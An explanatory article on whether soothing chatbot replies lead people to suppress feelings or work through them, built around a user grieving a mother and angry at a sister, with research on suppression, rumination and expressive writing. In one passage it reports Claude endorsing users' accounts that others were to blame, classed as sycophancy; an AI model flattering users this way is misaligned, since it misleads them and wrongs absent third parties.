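# Emotional support chatbots and whether they encourage people to suppress feelings or work through them

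## What is the worry about soothing replies?

Emotional support chatbots are AI systems that people talk to about their feelings, for example after a quarrel, a bereavement or a bad week at work. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, but most people use a general assistant. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 83% of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Critics worry that comforting replies from these systems teach people to push their feelings away, but some users say the conversations help them work out what they feel.

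### One message and five replies

Suppose a user types: "My sister didn't come to Mum's funeral. She said work was too busy. Now she's texting about who brings the potatoes for the family holiday, as if nothing happened. I can't even answer her. Mum would have wanted us all there and I keep crying about it." The user is expressing grief for their mother, anger at their sister's absence and resentment at her cheerful texts. They don't ask for anything in particular, so a chatbot could respond in several ways.

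A chatbot might reply, "Try to calm down before you answer her. Your family has been through enough this year, and a peaceful holiday matters more than who was right." This is a conflict-smoothing reply, which steers someone who feels wronged towards calm, compromise, forgiveness or the other side's view. It treats the quarrel as the problem and does not mention the funeral.

A chatbot could also respond to the user's distress without addressing the quarrel: "I'm so sorry. You don't have to settle any of this tonight. Put the phone down, breathe out slowly a few times and be gentle with yourself." This is a soothing reply, which is meant to reduce distress in the moment through comfort, reassurance or calming exercises. Unlike the advice to keep the peace, it doesn't require the user to give anything up.

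Endorsement means agreeing with a person's account of what caused the event or who is to blame: "Your sister was selfish. She has no right to a normal holiday after what she did." But the chatbot has only one side of the story. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with its assistant Claude, describes cases where Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Anthropic classes this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Emotional validation is narrower. A reply such as "Of course you're angry, after burying your mother without your sister there" acknowledges that the feeling makes sense but leaves open whether the sister had a good reason for her absence. Any of the replies here could begin with a validating sentence.

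Reframing offers another way to interpret the situation: "Some people stay away from funerals because they can't bear them. Could the texts about the holiday be a clumsy way of getting close to you again?" Because this example gives a sympathetic explanation of the sister's behavior, it can also work as a conflict-smoothing reply. Other reframings wouldn't excuse anyone. For example, a chatbot might suggest that the user is angry partly because they arranged the whole funeral alone.

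Finally, the chatbot could ask, "What hurts most: that she wasn't there, that you had to do it without her, or that she's acting as if it never happened?" This may help the user work out what is upsetting them, though it offers no comfort or opinion. A user who most minds having done it alone may want acknowledgement from the sister. Another may realize that they are crying about their mother, and that the sister is a smaller part of it than they had assumed in their anger.

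### Where the replies act on an emotion

Psychologists often classify ways of managing an emotion using James Gross's process model, which starts from a sequence of situation, attention, appraisal and response. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the example of a person whose boss has criticised them. The person focuses on the boss's angry eyes, appraises the situation ("I am going to get fired"), and responds with a faster heartbeat, shame and an apology. The apology may soften the boss, which changes the situation and starts the sequence again.

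People can intervene at any point in this sequence. *Latent Structure and Profiles of Emotion Regulation* lists the five resulting families of strategies, and the case of the sister includes an example of each.

| Family of strategies | What the person changes | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Which situations they enter | Stay away from the holiday |
| Situation modification | The situation they are in | Ask the sister to talk about the funeral before everyone arrives |
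| Attentional deployment | What they focus on | Watch a film instead of rereading the texts |
| Cognitive change | How they think about it | Consider that the sister stayed away out of dread |
| Response modulation | The feeling or its expression, once it has developed | Smile through dinner while furious, or breathe slowly until the anger eases |

Distraction belongs under attention, where *Emotional activation in a cognitive behavioral setting* also puts it. Thought suppression, which is trying to keep an unwanted thought or memory out of mind, fits best there too. Reappraisal is a form of cognitive change in which a person reinterprets a situation so that it arouses a different emotion. Reframing is reappraisal that someone else prompts. Expressive suppression, which is hiding the outward signs of an emotion while still feeling it, comes last in the sequence, under response modulation.

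Soothing is harder to classify because it is defined by its aim of lowering distress, which several families of strategies can serve. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* gives two examples of response modulation: forcing a smile, a typical act of suppression, and taking deep breaths, a typical calming exercise. The forced smile hides the anger from the sister without reducing it, whereas slow breathing is meant to reduce it. A soothing reply can also act earlier in the sequence. "Put the phone down" shifts the user's attention, and "you don't have to settle any of this tonight" changes how urgent the problem looks.

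Regulating a feeling doesn't have to mean lowering it. *Emotional activation in a cognitive behavioral setting* points out that regulation includes starting, strengthening and maintaining emotions. The endorsing reply therefore regulates the user's anger just as the soothing one does, probably by keeping it going. A strategy's place in the sequence also doesn't determine whether it is good for the person who uses it. Finding out whether suppression has drawbacks, for example, takes experiments and long-term studies.

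### Processing a feeling and going round in circles

Managing an emotion is different from getting over an event. *Psychometric properties of the emotional processing scale in individuals with psychiatric symptoms* distinguishes research on emotion regulation, which studies the strategies people use to influence their feelings, from research on emotional processing, which studies what stops people from overcoming a difficult event. The user could regulate their emotions well through the entire holiday and still come home no closer to getting over what happened.

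The psychologist Stanley Rachman set out the concept in *Emotional processing* (1980). Rachman hoped that one idea could connect seemingly unrelated clinical observations, such as obsessions, fears that return, abnormal grief reactions, nightmares and failed treatments. *Breaking the Cybernetic Code* quotes Rachman's definition, in which emotional disturbances "are absorbed and decline" until other experiences and behaviour can go on without disruption. By that standard, the user has processed the funeral when a text about potatoes no longer upsets them.

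Edna Foa and Michael Kozak proposed a mechanism for this idea in 1986. In their theory, a fear is a structure in memory that represents the feared thing, the person's responses to it and the meaning of both. For the structure to change, something must activate it, usually contact with the feared thing, and the person must then take in information that contradicts it. Someone afraid of dogs who runs at the first bark activates the fear but learns nothing new about dogs. In the user's case, the structure might link the empty seat at the funeral, a tight chest and the meaning "she didn't care about Mum or about me". The sister's texts activate it every time, but so far nothing has tested that meaning.

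The example stretches a theory about fear, although Rachman had grief in mind from the start. Evidence for the mechanism is also mixed. Prolonged exposure, a treatment that grew out of the theory, works for people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. In theory, treatment should succeed when fear rises and then fades within and between sessions. But according to *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms*, this pattern does not reliably predict success, and extinguished fears can return. It would be unwise to decide what makes a good reply from the theory alone.

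For conversations, emotional processing can be defined more simply as paying attention to a feeling long enough to name it, work out what it is about, and revise or confirm one's view of the event, so that reminders are less upsetting. A user who thinks the matter through and concludes that the sister did behave badly can still have processed the feeling.

Rumination, by contrast, is going over a distressing event repeatedly without reaching a new understanding or a decision. The two can look the same for the first half hour, since the person is upset and talking about the funeral in both. *Breaking the Cybernetic Code* makes a related criticism of the older theories, which it says don't explain what brings processing to an end. It lists worry and the over-analysis of memories among the habits that keep distress active. Co-rumination is rumination by two parties who keep returning to the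 problem together. A chatbot that asked "what hurts most?" every night for a month might well become one of those parties, since asking about a feeling doesn't guarantee that the person will process it.

### The worry in four links

Kelly Ziemer, a psychotherapist and assistant professor, puts the concern in terms of skills in Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear*. Many people turn to AI, in Ziemer's experience, because real conversations feel difficult and it is awkward to tell someone that they have hurt you. If people process their emotions mainly with a chatbot, they may never develop the skills they need for talking to others. The broader worry about soothing replies is a chain of four claims:

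1. Chatbots answer strong feelings with soothing or conflict-smoothing replies.
2. Such replies lead the user to stop expressing or examining the feeling.
3. The unexamined feeling returns, or the grievance behind it goes unaddressed.
4. Repetition makes this a habit.

The worry depends on all four links, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Link 1 is a claim about what chatbots write, which researchers can check by reading replies. Chatbots may endorse users' anger more often than they soothe it, and then the danger would be closer to making people angrier than to helping them suppress their anger.

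Link 3 combines two outcomes, a returning feeling and an unaddressed grievance, and one can occur without the other. The returning feeling is a prediction about the user's mind. It matches the model behind the emotional processing scale, in which avoiding or suppressing emotions blocks processing and may eventually contribute to psychiatric and bodily symptoms. The grievance is between two people, and it might remain unaddressed even if the user feels quite calm. If the user never mentions the funeral, the sister may think that everything is fine and has no occasion to explain or apologise, just as the boss in the earlier example would have had no apology to respond to.

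Link 4 describes a route into experiential avoidance, which is acting to escape unpleasant feelings or thoughts even when escaping them causes harm. Opening the app whenever the subject of the sister comes up, and closing it once the feeling has passed, could be experiential avoidance, though an evening of comfort after a funeral hardly counts.

The worry depends mostly on link 2, which people easily take for granted because "soothing" and "suppressing" seem closely related. Soothing is not itself suppression. After reading the soothing reply, a user might put the phone down, sleep and not think about the funeral again until the holiday. The same reply might instead steady the user enough to write three more paragraphs about the mother. The conflict-smoothing reply leads more directly to silence because it recommends dropping the subject, but the user can still refuse the advice and explain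 more fully why the funeral mattered. To establish link 2, researchers would have to compare what people write and do after different replies. They would also have to measure relief (feeling better just after a conversation) separately from recovery (being less disturbed when the event comes to mind later), as experiments with human listeners have done.

Users' own accounts give some reason to doubt link 2. Briana Vecchione and colleagues interviewed people who use chatbots for emotional support. In *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (2025), Vecchione reports that some described it as a kind of mindful journaling or emotional processing. One said it was like shining a flashlight on their emotions, while therapy was like turning on all the lights. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found people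 using chatbots to process emotions and rehearse difficult conversations, but also found tension between support and dependency. But these accounts show what people believe they are doing, and someone who is ruminating may sincerely call it processing.

People can express a feeling to a chatbot and suppress it everywhere else. In the Elon survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and one respondent wrote of telling it "how depressed I really am" while putting on "a fake smile" for friends and family. This person is a counterexample to link 2 on a simple reading, because they have put the feeling into words, but they are also a fair illustration of Ziemer's version of the worry. Much depends on whether they ever tell anyone else, and whether they would have done so without the chatbot.

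### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support range from about a tenth to a third, mostly because surveys ask about different things. The lowest figure comes from the narrowest question, in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), where 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% said they use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its standing panel on 17–23 February 2026, mainly online and with some telephone interviews, for a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2025) describes a national survey of younger people's use of chatbots for mental health advice.

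Elon University's headline figure is much higher, with 27% of adult internet users in the US counted as "AI companion users". The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 people online in May 2026 and matched them down to a sample of 4,031, of whom 1,000 qualified (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). But using AI for amusement was enough to qualify, and 66% of the group had done so. Only 32% had discussed their feelings or things on their minds, or about 9% of the whole sample, which is close to Pew's result.

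*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems, reports that 33% of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction in the past year. Because it combines these uses, the figure is not comparable with Pew's 10%.

Some figures are higher because they count only people who already use AI. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* surveyed 584 adults who already used generative AI tools and found that 29.3% had turned to them for emotional support or coping advice, rising to 47.0% among those in severe distress. People in severe distress, for whom a poor reply might matter most, are therefore over-represented among those who seek this support.

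Company data count conversations or messages instead of people. Anthropic took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and ran an automatic classifier over the remaining 639,000 or so. Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, which is under 1% of the total. For ChatGPT, a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Only 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection, ITPro reported in *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. These small shares are compatible with the surveys, because someone who confides in a chatbot once a month and asks it about spreadsheets every day counts as a "yes" in Pew's survey, but very few of their messages are personal.

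Topic labels may also miss some relevant messages. The message about the sister contains no request, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has a separate category, "expressing", for messages in which users express views or feelings without seeking information or action. In the 2025 study, that category made up a little over a tenth of messages, though it presumably includes a lot of small talk.

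The fourth link depends more on how often people return to a chatbot than on whether they have ever tried one. The most useful evidence here is the British survey, in which 8% of participants used AI for emotional or social purposes every week and 4% did so every day.

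## Does holding a feeling back do harm?

People who worry about soothing replies assume that holding a feeling back is harmful. Psychologists have tested this for both hiding a feeling (expressive suppression) and trying not to think about something (thought suppression). Hiding a feeling usually leaves it as strong as before and makes conversation harder. The evidence against thought suppression is weaker than its reputation suggests, at least for people without a mental disorder.

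### Hiding a feeling in the laboratory

In 1993 Gross and Levenson showed people a film. They asked some to watch it and others to behave so that "a person watching you would not know you were feeling anything". Those who hid their reactions showed less emotion but felt just as much. Their heart rate fell, probably because they moved less, but other measures suggested more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action.

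A later experiment, described in *Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002), compared hiding a feeling with reappraisal. Participants watched a short film of an arm amputation. Those who hid their disgust felt as much of it as those who simply watched, and their sympathetic nervous activity rose more. A third group used reappraisal, trying to think about the film in a way that left them feeling nothing. They reported less disgust and showed no extra rise in sympathetic activity. They may have reported less disgust only because the instructions asked them to feel less. But another laboratory found that reappraisal also changed how strongly people startled at a burst of noise, which is harder to fake.

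In *Hiding feelings* (1997), Gross and Levenson showed sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 women. Hiding amusement reduced it, so people who hide their feelings may lose some of the pleasure but stay just as sad. Suppression had no effect on the body during the neutral film, so the physical strain of suppression seems to come from holding back an emotion rather than from keeping still.

Hiding a feeling also takes attention. In experiments that Gross ran with Jane Richards, participants watched a film in which a husband confesses to an affair and the couple fight in front of their crying child. Those who hid their reactions did worse on a surprise test of what they had seen and heard. When the researchers used slides instead, people who hid their reactions remembered less of the information that came with each picture, but their memory for the pictures themselves was not impaired. The loss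 was as large for mild slides as for upsetting ones. Gross suspects that people silently give themselves instructions such as "I need to keep my face still", which make it harder to take in other words. In a quarrel, someone hiding their feelings could miss part of the other person's explanation.

In *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression*, Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003) studied suppression during conversation. Pairs of women who didn't know each other watched an upsetting film and then discussed it. Without telling the other woman, the researchers asked one member of each pair to hide her emotions, to reappraise or to respond naturally. Only suppression disrupted the conversation and increased the partner's blood pressure response. In a second study, suppression raised both women's blood pressure, reduced their rapport and made the woman hiding her emotions feel worse.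 Hiding emotions while watching a film alone had not made people feel worse. People who hide their feelings may also be less likely to get help. In two experiments described in *Smiling won't make you feel better*, participants were more willing to help someone who expressed a negative emotion.

Strangers discussing a film have little at stake, so later researchers studied couples. Shahar, Kalman-Halevi and Roth (2019) randomly assigned 140 couples to different ways of handling their emotions while they discussed a real conflict. In *Spontaneous suppression in dating couples*, Zerwas, Ebo and colleagues (2022) list this study among the experiments in which instructions to suppress emotions harmed the interaction for both people.

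Zerwas and colleagues studied what happens when people hide their feelings without being told to. They asked 196 dating couples to spend seven minutes discussing a disagreement and another seven discussing something good in the relationship, and then to rate how much emotion they had hidden. After the disagreement, people who had hidden more negative emotion thought the conversation had gone less well (a correlation of −0.30) and felt less connected (−0.23). Their partners mostly did not, and none of the bodily measures showed a harmful effect. Some of the strain in earlier experiments may therefore come from following an instruction to hide feelings. The ratings also don't show whether hiding feelings made the conversations worse, because people may hide their feelings when a conversation is already going badly.

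Even the finding that hiding a negative feeling doesn't reduce it is now less certain. PsyPost's *Expressive suppression can effectively reduce negative emotions under specific conditions* reports newer experiments in which hiding a feeling did reduce it, though less than reappraisal did. The comparison group in these experiments was given a general instruction to regulate emotion, whereas participants in the older studies simply watched, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Almost all of this research also uses films, pictures or conversations set up by an experimenter. According to *Controlling unwanted memories*, only a few studies have looked at hiding emotions that come from a person's own memories, such as holding back tears about a mother's funeral.

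### Averages across experiments

In *Dealing with feeling*, Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between groups in standard deviations. A positive *d* means the strategy moved the emotion in the intended direction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What participants tried to do | Average effect (*d*) |
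|---|---|
| Take another perspective | 0.45 |
| Reappraise what caused the emotion | 0.36 |
| Hide the expression of the emotion | 0.32 |
| Distract themselves | 0.27 |
| Reappraise their emotional response | 0.23 |
| Suppress the feeling itself | −0.04 |
| Suppress thoughts of the event | −0.12 |
| Concentrate on the feeling or its causes | −0.26 |

Hiding an emotion seems to do well here (0.32) on an average that combines what people felt, what they showed and how their bodies reacted. *Chapter 14* of an open psychology textbook separates these outcomes for response modulation, the family of strategies that includes hiding. These strategies had a large effect on behaviour (0.90) but no significant effect on reported feelings, and physiological arousal moved slightly in the wrong direction (−0.19). Much of the 0.32 therefore probably reflects people showing less emotion.

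A reply that says "try to calm down" encourages the user to suppress the feeling itself, so the result for that kind of suppression is more relevant to it. Participants who tried to stop feeling an emotion did not reduce it on average, while those who looked at the situation differently or turned to something else did somewhat better. Concentrating on the emotion made it worse in the short term. This is evidence against the idea that attention to a feeling is always good, but the experiments measured only immediate relief and would have missed any benefit that came later.

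### People who habitually hide their feelings

Because experimenters decide who suppresses their feelings, experiments can show what suppression causes, but only over minutes or hours. Surveys cover habits built up over years, but they can't show what causes what. Gross and John (2003) make this distinction about their own work in *Individual Differences in Two Emotion Regulation Processes*.

Gross and John wrote a ten-item questionnaire with statements such as "I keep my emotions to myself" and tested it on nearly 1,500 students. Students who suppressed their feelings more had less emotional support (a standardised coefficient of −0.48), lower life satisfaction (−0.34) and more symptoms of depression (about 0.25 on each of three scales). Acquaintances also rated these students' relationships as less close, although they didn't dislike the students. Students who reappraised more showed nearly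 the opposite pattern. The two habits were unrelated, so someone who often reappraises may hide their feelings either a lot or a little.

Habitual suppressors also reported more negative emotion, with coefficients of 0.36 and 0.39, but that analysis included only 49 students. The link disappeared once Gross and John accounted for how inauthentic the students felt. This suggests that the distress may come from knowing that one is presenting a false front, which could explain why hiding feelings for an hour in a laboratory rarely causes it. Suppressors also ruminated slightly more (0.18 and 0.19). Gross and John suggest that showing an emotion can change the situation that caused it, so people who hide the emotion lose that chance and keep going over the problem.

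Depression and having few friends could also lead a student to hold feelings back, since the student has fewer people to confide in and may expect a poor reception. The direction of cause is also unclear in *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology* (2010), in which Aldao and colleagues combined 241 results from 114 studies of people's usual strategies. Suppression had a medium to large association with symptoms of anxiety, depression, eating disorders and substance use, and rumination had a large one. If these strategies do contribute to symptoms, a chatbot that keeps someone dwelling on a grievance could do at least as much harm as one that encourages them to hide it.

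### Does an unwanted thought come back stronger?

The belief that suppressed thoughts return with more force owes much to a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Participants spend several minutes thinking and signal whenever a white bear comes to mind. One group first tries not to think of the bear, and then everyone may think about anything. In this phase, the group that tried to suppress the thought often reports more thoughts of the bear than the group that never tried. Psychologists call this the rebound effect.

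Wegner's explanation involves two processes. One takes effort and searches for other things to think about. The other takes little effort and checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which keeps that thought easily accessible. When the person relaxes or gets tired, the search stops and the thought returns.

Later analyses have weakened the finding. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium rebound on average, but between 18% and 46% of the individual results were in the opposite direction. When the most recent one corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, the rebound was no longer statistically significant. Even after that correction, it found that people usually succeed in thinking less about the bear while they are trying. They tend to fail while also doing something else demanding.

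A different experiment suggests that people can suppress a thought with lasting success. In the think/no-think task, participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and either recall the second or stop it from coming to mind. On a later test they remember the suppressed words less well than words they neither practised nor suppressed. Niczyporuk reports two meta-analyses that found a small to moderate effect in healthy people, but one of them found no significant effect across groups with clinical or milder symptoms. The task also tests memory for words, which is very different from getting over a bereavement.

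Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested thought suppression on real fears. They recruited 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and asked them to list events they dreaded and a reminder word for each. Over three days of online training, 61 participants practised suppressing their fears, while a comparison group of 59 suppressed neutral events. On each trial, participants looked at a reminder for four seconds, recognised the event and then stopped any further thought or image of it. They did this 36 times for each suppressed event.

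The suppressed fears did not rebound. Six of the 61 people found them more vivid after training, but five reported the same for fears they had left alone. On average, suppression made the fears less vivid and less upsetting. Participants also reported less anxiety and depression after training, and those with high anxiety or pandemic-related post-traumatic stress benefited most. The improvement in depression was still there three months later, but by then the suppressed fears were no more faded than those left alone. It's therefore unclear how the training produced the lasting benefit.

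These participants kept looking at the reminder, which someone who avoids every mention of their sister doesn't do. They also suppressed images of events that might never happen, whereas the user's grievance is about something that did happen, which the sister could still explain or apologise for. Mamat and Anderson's results are good evidence against a general ban on thought suppression, but they don't show that the user should put the funeral out of mind.

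People who score high on the White Bear Suppression Inventory, a questionnaire, have more symptoms of many disorders. But its questions cover both trying to avoid thoughts and having unwanted ones. According to Niczyporuk, studies that separate the two mostly find that the unwanted thoughts account for the link. People with persistent intrusive thoughts have more reason to suppress them and are less successful at it.

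For post-traumatic stress disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, the case against suppression is stronger. Patients already try to push unwanted thoughts away but keep having them, while treatments that bring them into contact with the distressing material are effective. But Niczyporuk notes that going back over a traumatic event immediately afterward may be harmful, and that specialists recommend absorbing tasks instead.

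### Flexibility and culture

If hiding an emotion is sometimes useful and sometimes harmful, being able to both show and hide emotions may matter more than preferring one or the other. George Bonanno and colleagues tested this idea in a 2004 study of college students in New York after the September 11 attacks. In the laboratory, the students exaggerated their expressions on some trials, hid them on others and behaved normally on the rest. Those who were better at both exaggerating and hiding were less distressed by the end of their second year, even after the researchers accounted for their initial distress. The study measured what students could do on request, so it doesn't show that they chose well in daily life.

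People can also hide and show feelings in the same conversation. *Suppression and expression as distinct emotion-regulation processes in daily interactions* (2018) argues that suppression and expression, which researchers often treat as opposites, are likely to occur independently and have different effects. For example, a person can tell their sister that the funeral hurt and still hold back the worst of their anger.

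The harm depends partly on what people around the suppressor expect. In *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007), Butler and colleagues found that Americans with Western European values who habitually suppressed their emotions had more negative emotion and were more concerned with protecting themselves. When asked to suppress their emotions during a conversation, Americans with these values became less responsive, and their partners saw them more negatively. Among women who held both Asian and European values, a graph in *Chapter 14* shows the harm from habitual suppression as absent or slightly reversed.

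Gross and John had found no consistent difference of this kind between ethnic groups, even though minority students suppressed more than European Americans did. This may be because they compared ethnic categories, while Butler's team measured values. In a family where restraint shows respect, the sister might read a composed face as courtesy, but in another she might read it as coldness or assume that all is well.

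### What this means for advice to stay calm

A user told to "try to calm down before you answer her" might leave the text until morning and then bring up the funeral. Nothing in this research suggests that a night's delay does harm, and distraction in the meantime has a modest benefit. The user might instead tell themselves to stop being angry, which the experiments suggest won't work. Advice that gives them something else to do, such as considering another explanation, has more support.

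The advice is most likely to do harm if the user takes it to mean "don't let her see that you're upset". They would probably stay angry during the holiday dinner and find it harder to listen. Hiding anger for one dinner is unlikely to do lasting damage and may be worth it for the rest of the family. The survey evidence is more concerning for someone who hides their feelings in most of their relationships and feels false doing it, although it can't establish that the habit causes their unhappiness.

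A chatbot that sees only one message can't easily tell which of these people it is advising. Access to past conversations may not solve this. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalised models could infer a user's personality from artificial chat histories and suggest a suitable way to regulate emotion. The models largely failed at this, relying mostly on surface similarities between the history and the new request. Before recommending restraint, a chatbot could ask whether the user has ever told the sister how they feel.

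## Does putting feelings into words help?

Hiding a feeling rarely makes it go away, and the obvious alternative is to put it into words. Psychologists have tested this mostly with expressive writing, in which people write about an upsetting experience in a few short sessions and nobody replies. On average it helps a little, but it seems to make things worse for some people who are brooding over a recent loss.

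### The original experiment

In *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, Pennebaker and Beall (1986) tested whether confiding a painful experience helps even without a listener's sympathy or advice by asking 46 students to write instead of talk. On four consecutive evenings, each student wrote alone in a cubicle for 15 minutes. The students then left their essays in a box by the door, identified only by a number.

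The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of four writing tasks. A comparison group described trivial things, such as their living room or the shoes they had on, as objectively as possible. The other three groups wrote about their own traumatic experiences and could choose a new one each evening. One group described only the events, one only their feelings, and one both. About a quarter of these essays dealt with a death. One woman wrote about her brother, who drowned on his first solo outing after she had taught him to sail.

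| What students wrote about | Change in negative mood after writing | Change in health centre visits for illness |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial topics | −1.0 | +1.00 |
| Events only | +0.6 | +1.18 |
| Feelings only | +1.7 | +1.25 |
| Events and feelings | +3.8 | 0.00 |

Students who wrote about their feelings left in a worse mood. If writing worked simply by releasing emotion, their mood should have improved. Any benefit came later. Visits to the student health centre rose by about one per student in three of the groups but stayed level among those who had written about both events and feelings. Some rise was likely anyway, because the six months after the experiment were more than twice as long as the period before it and included the winter.

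Each group had only 11 or 12 students, and the difference in visits narrowly missed statistical significance. Pennebaker and Beall also told the students at the end that writing might improve their health, which could have affected how readily they went to the health centre. Some students also began writing about their experiences on their own after the experiment, which may have affected the results.

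In a questionnaire four months later, one student who had written about both events and feelings reported, "Now it doesn't hurt to think about it," which would count as recovery. Another student in the same group wrote, "It made me think a lot—But I'm still in the same situation." Writing about the funeral might likewise make the memory easier to bear without changing the user's relationship with the sister.

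### How large is the benefit?

Later experiments mostly use 20-minute sessions on three consecutive days. A 1998 meta-analysis of 13 studies found an average *d* of 0.49, about a medium effect. Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 studies found only 0.15, according to *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018).

A *d* of 0.15 is equivalent to a correlation (*r*) of about .075 between doing the writing and faring better afterwards. A randomly chosen person from the writing group would be better off than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if writing had no effect. The writing accounts for roughly 0.6% of the variation in how people fared. Frattaroli argued that even an effect this small matters in practice, because writing is free and people can do it by themselves.

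Reinhold and colleagues looked only at depressive symptoms and left out trials that recruited people because of physical illness, trauma or post-traumatic stress. In 39 trials with 4,009 participants, writing lowered symptoms by 0.09 standard deviations straight after the last session. At the first follow-up, about six months later on average, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. The benefit may not have faded, though, because only about a third of the comparisons included a measurement straight after the writing.

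Guo (2023) found a benefit with the opposite timing, at follow-up but not immediately after the writing sessions. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* describes this meta-analysis of 31 trials with 4,012 participants, in which writing reduced symptoms by 0.12 standard deviations. The benefit was larger when sessions were one to three days apart. Guo counted anxiety and stress as well as depression and required every trial to have a follow-up, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both analyses rule out a large average benefit.

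Writing with professional help may be considerably more effective. Reinhold and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine studies in which trained therapists led writing treatments for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, with an average effect of 0.81. These people had a therapist and a disorder whose treatment often involves going back over the memory, so the result is weak evidence of how much writing alone would help someone in an ordinary family quarrel.

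The average effect may also be small because many participants put little effort into the writing. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, analysed data from 833 students who wrote online in three 15-minute sessions. Some received the usual instructions to explore their deepest thoughts and feelings. Others first read a message saying that everyone has painful emotions, that these pass, and that they should treat themselves as kindly as they would a close friend. A comparison group wrote about how they used their time.

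Two weeks later, the three groups had similar levels of depression. But among the roughly 29% who had written the most (more than about 1,700 words in total), those who had read the message were less depressed than those in the other two groups. The usual instructions didn't help, however much people wrote. The researchers didn't control how much people wrote, so the long essays may simply have come from people who find writing easy. The message is still interesting because it resembles emotional validation.

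### Why might writing help?

Pennebaker and Beall proposed that keeping a painful experience to oneself takes physical effort, that the strain eventually contributes to illness, and that writing helps by ending the effort. Their results fit this only partly. Students who described only the events often revealed things they had told few people, yet they did no better than the comparison group, perhaps because they were still holding back the feelings. A bigger problem for the explanation is that people also benefit from writing about things they had no reason to hide. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies of writing about pleasant topics, such as gratitude or one's best possible future, and found fairly consistent gains in wellbeing, though it rated every study as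 poor or fair in quality.

Writing may also work as exposure, in which repeated contact with a distressing memory gradually weakens the reaction to it. In the 1986 experiment, blood pressure in the group that wrote about both events and feelings rose during the first session and fell during the later ones, but students felt worse after writing as the week went on. In a later experiment by Klein and Boals, described in *Leisure Activities*, students who wrote about a negative experience had fewer intrusive thoughts than those who wrote about a positive or neutral one. This roughly fits the exposure explanation, though a clearer understanding of the event could have the same effect.

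A third explanation is that writing turns a jumble of memories into a coherent account. Researchers have looked for signs of this by counting causal words such as "because" and insight words such as "realise" or "understand". In a 1996 analysis by Pennebaker, Mayne and Francis, people whose health or grades improved after writing, or who found jobs, had used few of these words at first and many by the last day. This suggests that they were building a story as they wrote, but as Smyth et al. point out, the evidence is only correlational. People who are already recovering may find it easier to explain what happened.

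Bourassa, Manvelian and colleagues (2017), in *Tell me a story*, studied 109 adults who had recently separated from their spouses. Those who reported a more coherent story had less distress and depression seven and a half months later, but they also tended to be less caught up in the separation to begin with. Here too, a coherent story may have helped people recover, or it may have been a sign that they were already coping.

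### Does naming a feeling calm it?

Part of the benefit might come from affect labelling, which is simpler than telling a story. It means identifying a feeling and putting it into words, as when someone says "I'm jealous" or "this is grief". *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy* (Ariely, Mokady and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which labelling reduced reported distress as much as reappraisal or distraction did. Brain scans show less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, when people label what they feel. On Twitter, negative emotion fell quickly after users stated a feeling outright, though it might have fallen anyway.

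Whether labelling a feeling helps seems to depend on how strong the feeling is. In an experiment reported in *Affect labeling*, labelling lowered people's distress when the material was highly unpleasant but raised it when the material was mild. Asking someone to name a passing irritation could therefore make it feel worse.

Naming a feeling can also get in the way of seeing the situation differently. In a study by Nook and colleagues, summarised by Ariely and colleagues, people looked at unpleasant pictures. Labelling their feelings alone did not change their distress, and people who labelled a feeling before reappraising a picture got less relief than those who reappraised straight away. Nook's team suspected that choosing a word makes the first interpretation harder to change. Someone who settles on "betrayed" may struggle to consider that the sister was afraid of the funeral. Ariely and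 colleagues suggest that the benefits of engaging with a feeling could take longer to appear than a short experiment allows.

### When writing makes things worse

People often feel worse for a while after writing about their feelings, so some researchers advise against doing it alone at home. But Frattaroli found better results when people wrote at home or somewhere private. Feeling worse at first may be acceptable if people recover afterward, but some people don't.

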